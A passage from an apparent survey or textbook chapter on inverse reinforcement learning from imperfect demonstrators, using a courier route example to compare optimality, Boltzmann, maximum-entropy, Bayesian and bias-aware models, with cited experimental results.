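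With a little more data, no value of w fits. Suppose she also delivers to a second customer, for whom the market route takes 10 minutes and the main road 16, and that she again uses both. Now w has to be 6 as well as 4. If the observer also lets the penalty per minute, c, vary, the two ties require w = 4c and w = 6c, which is possible only if c and w are both zero. The zero reward is then the only reward function left.

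Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) report in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin methods often have a related problem, in which no single reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They attribute this to both imperfect demonstrators and planning models that leave out part of the situation.

### How demonstrators fall short

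People depart from optimal behaviour in several ways:

- Random slips: the rider means to turn into the market and misses the turning.
- Stable biases: a student decides every evening to start revising tomorrow.
- Missing information: the rider has never heard of route A.
- Learning: in her first week she tries both routes to find out which is quicker.
- Uneven skill: the record mixes her trips with those of a trainee who keeps getting lost.
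- Outright failure: she gives up halfway and takes the parcel home.

These departures appear differently in the record. Slips are scattered, so a long record may show that they are rare. A bias recurs, so it can look exactly like a preference, however long the record is. Learning can be seen in the order of the trips, which the optimality condition ignores. A failure may be better evidence of what the demonstrator wanted to avoid than of what she wanted.

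Data cleaning can remove some suboptimal trajectories before inference begins. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS tracks from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. This filtering is reasonable, but a driver who goes round in circles may be lost, and removing such trips makes drivers as a group look more competent than they are.

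### Why assume optimality at all

Treating demonstrations as optimal is fairly reasonable in many applications, because engineers can choose skilled demonstrators. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe how researchers used an expert pilot's flights to learn his preferences over 24 features, and then used the resulting reward function to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, observe that good demonstrations are often plentiful, as they are for driving. Demonstrating a task may also be far easier than specifying its goal. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks his students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

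Assuming optimality also keeps the problem simple. It adds no unknowns, such as how often the demonstrator makes mistakes or which biases she has, and it leads to linear inequalities that standard software can solve. Any richer behavioural model has extra parameters, which the observer must either estimate from the same limited demonstrations or make up.

An imitator may not need the true reward, as with the rider who always took A, but this argument depends on the rider being optimal. If she takes A on seven trips and B on three, the inferred w = 4 makes the routes equally good, so a machine that optimises the inferred reward could take B every day. It would then lose four minutes per trip, while the rider loses only 1.2 on average.

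The argument from skill also has limits. An engineer can choose the best pilot, but someone who wants to know what ordinary people value can't replace them with people who are better at getting what they value. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. Their algorithm for large state spaces already relaxed the optimality requirement somewhat. Martin explains that the program may violate the optimality condition, but it counts every shortfall double.

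### Matching features instead of finding the reward

The first major relaxation came from giving up on the reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise a reward of the form R(s) = α·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k known features of the state, such as the lane a car is in or whether it has just hit another, and α is a list of unknown weights. They define the feature expectations of a policy as

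μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗφ(sₜ) ],

the expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's expected return is then α·μ(π). If an imitator's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's for every α of length at most one. The imitator can therefore perform as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, by as wide a margin as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. When no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε. For a confidence of 1 − δ, Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to observe

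m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. This number depends on how many features there are and not on how many states.

The rider's two features are minutes and market crossings. Her ten trips average 11.2 minutes and 0.7 crossings, and a courier who takes A with probability 0.7 matches both averages. His expected return is −11.2 − 0.7w, which equals hers for any w. This calculation does not require her trips to be optimal, but the courier also copies her mistakes, so he loses 1.2 minutes per trip.

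In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each. One style was careful, and another consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, including the crashes. The learned weight on collisions was negative for the careful style and positive for the aggressive one. The weights generally made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. However, the algorithm cannot distinguish a driver who crashes on purpose from one who crashes through incompetence if their feature expectations agree.

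Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly. Ziebart and colleagues object that matching the features of suboptimal behaviour requires a mixture of policies, and that Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among the many mixtures that may match them.

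### Paying for exceptions

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, keep the search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look best, but allow exceptions. For each demonstrated path yᵢ, they require

α·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max [ α·f(y) + L(y) ],

where f(y) is the total of each feature along a path y, and the maximum runs over all possible paths. The loss L(y) is larger for paths that differ more from the demonstration, for instance because they visit more places that the teacher did not. The demonstrated path therefore has to beat a very different path by more than it has to beat a similar one. The slack variable ζᵢ is the amount by which it fails to do so. The algorithm looks for the weights that keep both the total slack and the weights themselves small.

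To see the effect of slack, fix the price of a minute at 1, set the loss for taking the other route at 2, and leave out the preference for small weights. A trip on A then needs slack of w − 2 if w is above 2, and none otherwise. A trip on B needs 6 − w if w is below 6. The total for the record is

7 max(0, w − 2) + 3 max(0, 6 − w).

It is 18 at w = 0, falls to its minimum of 12 at w = 2, and rises to 20 at w = 4. With w = 2, the planner values route D at −13 and accepts it. The three mistakes no longer determine the answer because the seven good trips outweigh them.

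The estimate is still wrong, and it depends on the loss that the engineer chose. With a loss of 1 instead of 2, the minimum moves to w = 3, where D and B tie. The estimate also depends on which route the rider takes most often. If the rider had taken B by mistake on seven trips and A on three, the estimate would be w = 6, further from the truth than the strict optimality model's w = 4. Slack is therefore a remedy for occasional errors. This fits Syed, Bowling and Schapire's description of Ratliff and colleagues as assuming that the expert's policy is not very different from the optimal one.

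Ziebart and colleagues found that, on the Pittsburgh taxi data, routes predicted by maximum margin planning shared 75.3% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, compared with 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route. This comparison measures route prediction, so it does not establish how well either approach recovers what the drivers wanted.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire's method, published in 2007, can produce an apprentice who outperforms the demonstrator. It requires the observer to know the direction in which each feature counts. One might know that speed is good and collisions are bad, for example, without knowing how much each matters. After flipping the bad features so that more is always better, the weights α are all non-negative and can be scaled to add up to one. The apprentice then plays a game against an opponent who picks the weights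 that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert:

v\* = max min [ α·μ(π) − α·μ_E ].

The maximum is over the apprentice's policies, the minimum is over the weights, and μ_E is the expert's feature expectations. The apprentice can always match the expert by copying it, so v\* is never negative. If some policy is better than the expert's on every feature, v\* is positive, and the apprentice outperforms the expert by at least v\* whatever the true weights are.

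For the record of seven trips by A and three by the main road, v\* is zero. An apprentice who took A more often would save time but cross the market more often, and the opponent could put all the weight on the market. Suppose the rider had also missed an exit on each of the three main-road trips and needed 18 minutes instead of 14. An apprentice could take A just as often, avoid the detour, and be 1.2 minutes faster on average with the same number of crossings. By taking A slightly less often, the apprentice could beat her on both features. The game thus corrects mistakes that are bad under every reward function it considers, but not those that might be preferences, such as her real mistake of taking the main road at all.

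In a driving simulation, Syed and Schapire compared the game with the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two feature-matching algorithms. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, with 1.1 per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while the game's policy kept the high speed but cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Feature matching again copied the demonstrator, with 2.23 collisions per second. The game's policy drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

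Those last results are identical to the algorithm's results with no demonstrator. So when the expert is bad enough, the improvement comes entirely from what the observer already knew about the features. If the observer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. When the observer does this for every feature, v\* is always zero and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert. Syed, Bowling and Schapire call the guarantee a kind of insurance against bad experts, but this insurance requires the observer to know whether at least some features are good or bad.

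None of these methods identifies w without a further assumption. Feature matching works for every w and so does not single one out, slack variables need good trips to outnumber bad ones, and the game requires the signs to be known in advance. A later proof shows that any observer needs a behavioural model. Optimality is only one such model, and it discards useful information. A split of seven trips to three gives the same answer as 999 to one, although the proportions are the best evidence in the record of how much the rider cares.

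## Modelling random mistakes

To use those proportions, an observer needs a behavioural model that allows for mistakes. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over the available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1 and the model turns into the optimality model. For values in between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. This is the economists' formula with β in place of 1/σ and mistakes in place of hidden conditions.

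### From proportions to preferences

Dividing the rider's probability of taking A by her probability of taking B, and taking the logarithm, gives

log(π(A)/π(B)) = β(Q\*(A) − Q\*(B)) = β(4 − w).

In the record of seven trips on A and three on B, the log-odds are log(7/3) = 0.847, so the best-fitting value is w = 4 − 0.847/β. It depends heavily on β:

| β | Estimated w | Value of route D | Better route, D or B (−14) |
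|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.24 | −10.76 | D |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | −13.31 | D |
| 1 | 3.15 | −14.15 | B |
| very large | 4 | −15 | B |

A careful rider would seldom waste four minutes, so an observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that the market bothers her almost enough to make the two routes equally attractive. An observer who assumes β = 0.2 attributes the trips on B to carelessness and infers that she slightly enjoys the market. Her true w of 0 corresponds to a β of about 0.21. An observer can't tell from the record which row of the table is correct, because every row gives A a probability of exactly 0.7.

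The proportions now at least affect the estimate. With β = 1, an even split gives w = 4, a nine-to-one split in favour of A gives 1.8, and a 999-to-one split gives −2.9. If all the trips are on A, there is no best estimate, because a lower w always fits slightly better. The observer then needs a lower limit on w or a prior belief about it.

If the observer put no restriction on the two rewards, the record would determine only the product β(R(A) − R(B)) = 0.847. Doubling β would halve the difference between the rewards without changing their order, so β would only rescale the reward function. Rawat and Rust similarly note that choice probabilities identify only differences between Q-values. In the rider's reward, however, a minute always counts as 1. The four-minute gap can't shrink when β grows, so w has to change instead. Whenever an observer fixes the weight of one part of the reward in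 advance, changing β changes the other weights in this way.

### Choosing between whole trajectories

The maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues applies the same exponential rule to complete trajectories. If f(τ) is the total of each feature along trajectory τ, and α the list of feature weights, then in an environment without chance

P(τ) = exp(α·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(α·f) over all possible trajectories. The overall size of the weights does the work of β. The formula comes from feature matching. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no trajectory beyond what the match requires. This supplies the principle that they found missing in Abbeel and Ng's mixtures.

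The trajectory model and the Boltzmann model are identical for a single choice but can differ for a sequence of choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first turning. The trajectory model gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability equally at the first turning, so the separate path gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. It splits the probability equally because Q\* depends only on the best continuation, so a second continuation that is just as good doesn't raise it. Under the Boltzmann model, the best policy may therefore not be the most probable one.

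Suppose the market street forks into two equally quick lanes. The trajectory model now counts route A twice, and the log-odds become log 2 + β(4 − w). With β = 0.5, the seven-to-three record gives w = 3.69 instead of 2.31. The better estimate depends on how the rider decides. If she compares three complete routes, the trajectory model is right. If she first decides whether to cross the market and picks a lane when she gets there, counting the lanes separately makes her look more averse to the market than she is.

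On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the trajectory model did somewhat better than the Boltzmann model. Its most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. It predicted at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, while the Boltzmann model did so on 50.4%. The average log probability of a real route was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann model, so a typical route was almost three times as probable under the trajectory model. Both models predicted routes better than maximum margin planning did.

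### The fitting loop

Fitting the trajectory model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take the current guess at the weights. The first guess can be arbitrary.
2. Work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each action in each state under those weights.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to find how often the model visits each state, and add up the features of those visits. These are the expected feature counts.
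4. Subtract the expected counts from the observed ones. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collected more of than the model did, and lower the weight of any that she collected less of.

The difference in the last step is the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which the fit improves fastest. The backward and forward passes avoid listing every path, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the environment is deterministic, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the starting guess does not affect the result.

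The rider averaged 0.7 market crossings per trip. With β = 0.5 and a first guess of w = 0, the model predicts 0.88, which is too many, so w has to rise. If the observer raises w by ten times the excess in each round, the guesses are 0, 1.81, 2.30 and 2.31, where they stay.

When the loop stops, the model's feature counts equal the demonstrator's. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, the model therefore gets the same reward as she does, mistakes included, whatever her true weights are. But a planner can maximise the fitted reward rather than imitate the fitted behaviour. With w = 2.31, that means riding A every day, which saves the 1.2 minutes per trip that her mistakes add. A noise model can improve on the demonstrator in this way if the fitted reward is close enough to the true one.

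### Environments with random outcomes

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues extended the trajectory model to random environments with an approximation. They multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of the transitions along it, on the assumption that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. The lorry that lengthens route A from 10 minutes to 30 on one morning in ten shows what can go wrong. With β = 1, the weight of route A is

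0.9 · exp(−10 − w) + 0.1 · exp(−30 − w).

The second term is too small to have much effect, so the approximation treats A as if it took 10.1 minutes, when the average is 12. An observer who saw A chosen on seven trips out of ten would infer w = 3.05 using the approximation and w = 1.15 using the average time.

The approximation gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, as though the rider could count on a clear street when she chooses. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by requiring each action to depend only on the states seen so far. They maximise the causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows when she takes it. In discounted form, the solution is

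Random mistakes can be modelled by assuming that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so actions with higher Q-values are more likely, but worse ones are still possible. Here, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) is the reward for the action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)), which also ensures that the action probabilities sum to one.

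The first line averages over the possible next states, and the second takes a soft maximum over the agent's possible actions. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one gives the standard algorithm for computing an optimal policy. The fitting loop is the same as before, except that step 2 uses these action probabilities.

The 2010 paper tests the method on a simulated helicopter. The researchers took an optimal controller for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller from these flights, because no optimal flight, under any cost function, matched the features of the noisy ones. The controller that was optimal for the causal-entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true costs, and often better. Theory guarantees that it will do at least as well in this setting, where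 costs are quadratic. Because the added noise was random, the test does not cover systematic errors, such as those of a pilot who always drifts to the left.

### A distribution over rewards

A single best-fitting w conceals how many other values fit almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep them all and attach a probability to each. The observer begins with a prior distribution P(R) over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule:

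P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ; R).

The likelihood of the demonstrations is a product of Boltzmann probabilities, one for each recorded action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her reward and that her policy doesn't change over time. The model therefore covers an agent who makes random mistakes, but not one who is exploring or still learning.

Suppose the observer considers the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 for w, thinks them equally likely beforehand, and sets β to 0.5. After seven trips on A and three on B, the probabilities of these values are about 18%, 56%, 25% and 1%. The true value, 0, therefore keeps a probability of about 18%, though the strict optimality model had excluded it. The mean of w is about 2.2. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a planner can minimise expected loss by optimising the mean reward function, because expected return is linear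 in the reward. At w = 2.2, route D is worth −13.2, so the planner prefers it to B.

The distribution describes the observer's uncertainty about w only if β is right. If the rider keeps to the same proportions for 100 trips, an observer using the wrong β becomes more than 99.9% sure that w = 2, which is incorrect.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no information, a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably carry little reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range for tasks with a few valuable goals. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards can thus be understood as a belief that most rewards are small.

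Larger problems have too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It takes a random walk through reward functions that favours probable ones, and it recomputes the best policy only when the old one stops being optimal. They tested it on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with two imperfect demonstrators. One was a reinforcement learning agent that stopped training before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. Neither demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, so the method can tolerate some error in its model of mistakes. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) made each sampling step take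 much less computation and extended this kind of sampling to continuous states.

### One β, or one per feature

The simplest approach is to choose or estimate a single β for the whole data set. We can estimate β for the rider because the weight on minutes is fixed and the time saved can vary. For the second customer, the market route takes 10 minutes and the main road 16, so her log-odds of taking the market route are β(6 − w). If, over many trips, she takes it 78% of the time for this customer and 70% of the time for the first, subtracting one log-odds equation from the other gives β = 0.21, and w is then close to 0. With only ten trips to the second customer, a single trip can change the estimates substantially. Eight trips by the market route would give w = 0.86, while seven would give β = 0, which leaves w undetermined.

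A single β also assumes that the demonstrator takes equal care over everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. While concentrating on keeping the cup upright, the person passes a laptop at varying distances. They give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢαᵢfᵢ(τ) ).

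If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of the weight αᵢ fits equally well, so the robot can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop from one who forgot about it. For the rider, the log-odds become 4β₁ − β₂w, where β₁ applies to minutes and β₂ to crossings. If she never thinks about the market while choosing, β₂ is zero, and β₁ = 0.21 fits her record for any w.

Merker and colleagues respond by having the robot ask for more demonstrations. It looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names one that it is uncertain about, and asks people to attend to that feature in new demonstrations. It then gives the feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 participants gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised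 scale. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed its current behaviour. The effect is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

### One β per demonstrator

Data sets often mix skilled and unskilled people. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use the record of who gave which demonstration. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i follows a shared optimal policy π\* with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks an action at random:

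πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s)π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions).

The expertise ρᵢ(s) depends on the state, because someone may be good at one part of a task and bad at another. ILEED estimates the policy and everyone's expertise together, without prior information about who is skilled. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames, with an average improvement of 7%.

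The estimates are not always unique. If one rider takes A on 70% of trips and another on 90%, the optimal policy could be to take A always, with expertise of 0.4 and 0.8, or equally to take A 90% of the time, with expertise of 0.5 and 1. Beliaev and colleagues show that ILEED can resolve this ambiguity if it is given the skills each state requires and the states share skills in a suitable way. ILEED also learns a policy but not a reward function, and its model makes a ruinous mistake no less likely than a trivial one.

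Its successor, IRLEED, does learn a reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator two kinds of imperfection. Demonstrator i acts on the weights α + εᵢ instead of the shared weights α, and chooses with precision βᵢ:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢQᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the soft Q-function for the weights α + εᵢ. The bias εᵢ covers a rider who consistently overrates the danger of the market, and βᵢ covers one who is merely erratic. The fitting loop compares feature counts as before, but separately for each person. It adjusts εᵢ to match that person's counts and adjusts α to match everyone's, giving more influence to those with a higher βᵢ. It lowers βᵢ when the model of that person earns more than the person did, by the person's own estimated reward.

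The likelihood allows the method to set the shared weights to zero and explain each person's demonstrations entirely by their bias. For large problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases. The shared reward then roughly represents what the demonstrators have in common, so it will include any mistake they all make.

They first tested IRLEED in a small grid world, with five simulated demonstrators at each of 121 combinations of bias and precision. Its policies earned on average 30.3% more than those from maximum-entropy IRL. The gain was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but biased. The next tests used two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and Lunar Lander. The baselines were ILEED and inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), an IRL method that treats all demonstrators alike. The results for Lunar Lander, without further access to the environment, are typical. A score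 of 1 equals the best demonstrator in the data set:

| Demonstrators | Their average | IQ | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic and biased | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Erratic only | 0.54 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED outperformed the best demonstrator in all three flawed data sets but gained nothing when the data were clean. ILEED, which has no term for bias, predictably did badly when demonstrators were biased. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, IRLEED did better than IQ with a mixture of good and bad trajectories, but both did worse than when they learned from the good trajectory alone.

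These tests favoured IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators deviated in roughly the ways it assumes. Another experiment added recordings of skilled human players to simulated expert play in two Atari games. In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910, IQ 755 and ILEED 802. In Qbert, IRLEED scored 9,336, IQ 8,182 and ILEED 5,511. But the human recordings came from web browsers and differed from the simulated play in colour and frame rate, so IRLEED's advantage may have come as much from handling mismatched images as from handling human error. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid world, and they offer no guarantee that it is better than the one from ordinary IRL.

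Research in this area generally has too little human data. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods that train an agent to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrations. Some demonstrations came from trained agents and others from people controlling a simulated hand. The form of learned reward that worked best with artificial demonstrations did not work best with human ones, and Orsini and colleagues conclude that methods tested only on artificial data may perform poorly on human data. Their artificial demonstrators were competent agents without added noise, so the study does not establish how human mistakes differ from Boltzmann noise, but it is a reason to distrust results from simulated demonstrators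 alone.

### Mistakes that repeat

All the models with a single β assume that the demonstrator takes the better action more often than the worse one, so they treat a mistake made more than half the time as a preference. Suppose that the rider, with her true w still 0, takes B by mistake on seven trips and A on three. The log-odds change sign, and the estimate becomes w = 4 + 0.847/β, which is 5.69 for β = 0.5 and 8.24 for β = 0.2. Every positive β gives a w above 4, and lowering β to treat her as more careless, which helped before, now increases the error.

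The same thing happened in Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid world. The demonstrators' flaws led them to one corner too often, and maximum-entropy IRL gave that corner too high a reward. IRLEED removed most of the distortion because the demonstrators differed in their biases. IRLEED would have no such differences to use with only one demonstrator, or with several who share a bias.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) show the effect on a much larger scale in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses, usually with a fixed β. Horter and colleagues took questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, such as anchoring on a first impression, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. After training on these labels, the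 model's accuracy on the questions fell from 42.4% to about 1.8%, and none of the four fixed values of β they tried made a noticeable difference.

Their remedy is to give each response its own β. A second language model judges how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and β falls towards zero as that likelihood rises. With the same labels, the trained model answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. Even with five biased labels for every sound one, it answered 53.5% correctly. The improvement depended on how well the judge could identify biased choices. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was little better than chance, the share rose by at most one point. The mixture of labels was the same in both cases,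 so it does not explain the difference.

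## Modelling biases, false beliefs and learning

A low β gives a biased choice less weight as evidence, but the choice may still be informative about what the person wants. For example, someone who gives in to temptation behaves differently from someone who felt none. An observer who knows how a bias works can compute what a person with that bias would do under each candidate reward function, and keep the candidates that match the observed behaviour.

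### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, apply this idea to people who have false beliefs or who make plans and then abandon them. They explain the abandoned plans by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that lies d steps ahead by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but switches to the $100 on day 30. Ordinary discounting by γ never causes such a reversal, because a day's delay always multiplies a value by the same factor.

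The agent chooses with Boltzmann probabilities based on an expected utility that depends on the delay d:

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

When she acts, d is 0. She expects to take the action a′ next, but she may be wrong. A "Naive" agent expects her future self to weigh things as she does now, so she predicts a′ using the delay d + 1. A "Sophisticated" agent knows her future self will start again from a delay of 0.

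In one example, Alice sets off by the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. No fixed preference explains this, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. A Naive agent would do this if she preferred the café from a distance but found the doughnuts irresistible up close. Beth, who is Sophisticated, takes a longer path that avoids the shop. If Alice is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted them.

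A similar bias could mislead an observer of couriers. Suppose that a second courier has w = 1 and k = 1, with steps of one minute, and that the market begins right outside the depot, so he feels its penalty in full. The four minutes that B adds come at the end of the trip, and he counts them as only 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13 + 1/14 = 0.32. Apart from random slips, he therefore takes B every day, spending four extra minutes to avoid a penalty worth one minute to him. An observer who uses the optimality model infers w ≥ 4, while one who knows his k infers w ≥ 0.32, which includes the true value.

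An observer who does not know k cannot choose between these readings from the courier's trips alone, but a record of his plans would help. Ten hours ahead, a biased courier discounts every minute of the trip almost equally and plans to take A, whereas an unbiased courier with a w above 4 would plan to take B and then take it.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer whose model leaves out the bias. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns her an unknown reward, minus a little for each day of delay. A rational agent would work on the first day or never, but she waits until the last. After six days, a model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to the finished task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the model fitted the whole sequence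 as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and the type of agent together, starting from uniform priors. They had no access to true preferences, so they compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated explanations of paths like Alice's and Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the agent was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people explained the paths in their own words without knowing what the agent believed. The people and the model agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences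 above time inconsistency.

The third experiment showed 50 people an agent who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true split may be even. Even so, many participants did not assume that people like best what they choose most often. Agreement with human judges is good evidence for the model only if people are good at judging one another's preferences, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

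### Things the demonstrator overlooks

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may enjoy sliding, or may not have noticed the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model the second possibility. Their driver first chooses a set C of objects to think about, and then follows the policy that would be best if nothing else existed. The value of a set is

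VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|,

where V(s, π_C) is the return that the resulting policy earns in the real situation, and |C| is the number of objects, which stands for mental effort. A driver with no attentional habits would tend to include the car ahead and leave out one parked across the street. Habits enter as weights λ on types of object:

P(C | s) ∝ exp( VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢφᵢ(s, C) ),

where φᵢ counts the objects of type i in the set. A negative weight on ice describes someone who tends to ignore it, perhaps because she learned to drive in southern California. The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable, summing over all the sets that the driver might have had in mind.

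In a small grid world, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits. The method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but those for parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually took them into account, which made the habit hard to infer from their behaviour. A second test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real driving records, with a simulated driver in one of the cars. Here the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

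The researchers also tried to use standard IRL to explain a driver who ignored ice. They supplied the true reward function and let the algorithm adjust the noise, the discounting and a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting policy was noisier than the driver's and sometimes missed the destination. It also favoured one of two ice patches that the driver had visited about equally often. In this case, no bonus of the permitted form could reproduce the effect of inattention. However, the main method estimates habits given a known reward and does not estimate the reward itself, and no human drivers took part.

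### Mistakes that reveal more

A biased demonstrator can be more informative than a perfect one if the observer knows the bias. Suppose w is 0, 1, 2 or 3. An optimal rider takes A for all four values, so an observer cannot tell them apart from her choices. A Boltzmann-rational rider with β = 0.5 takes A on 88%, 82%, 73% or 62% of trips, respectively. An observer who knows β can identify w from enough trips, although telling 88% from 82% reliably would take several hundred.

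Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measure this advantage by mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π).

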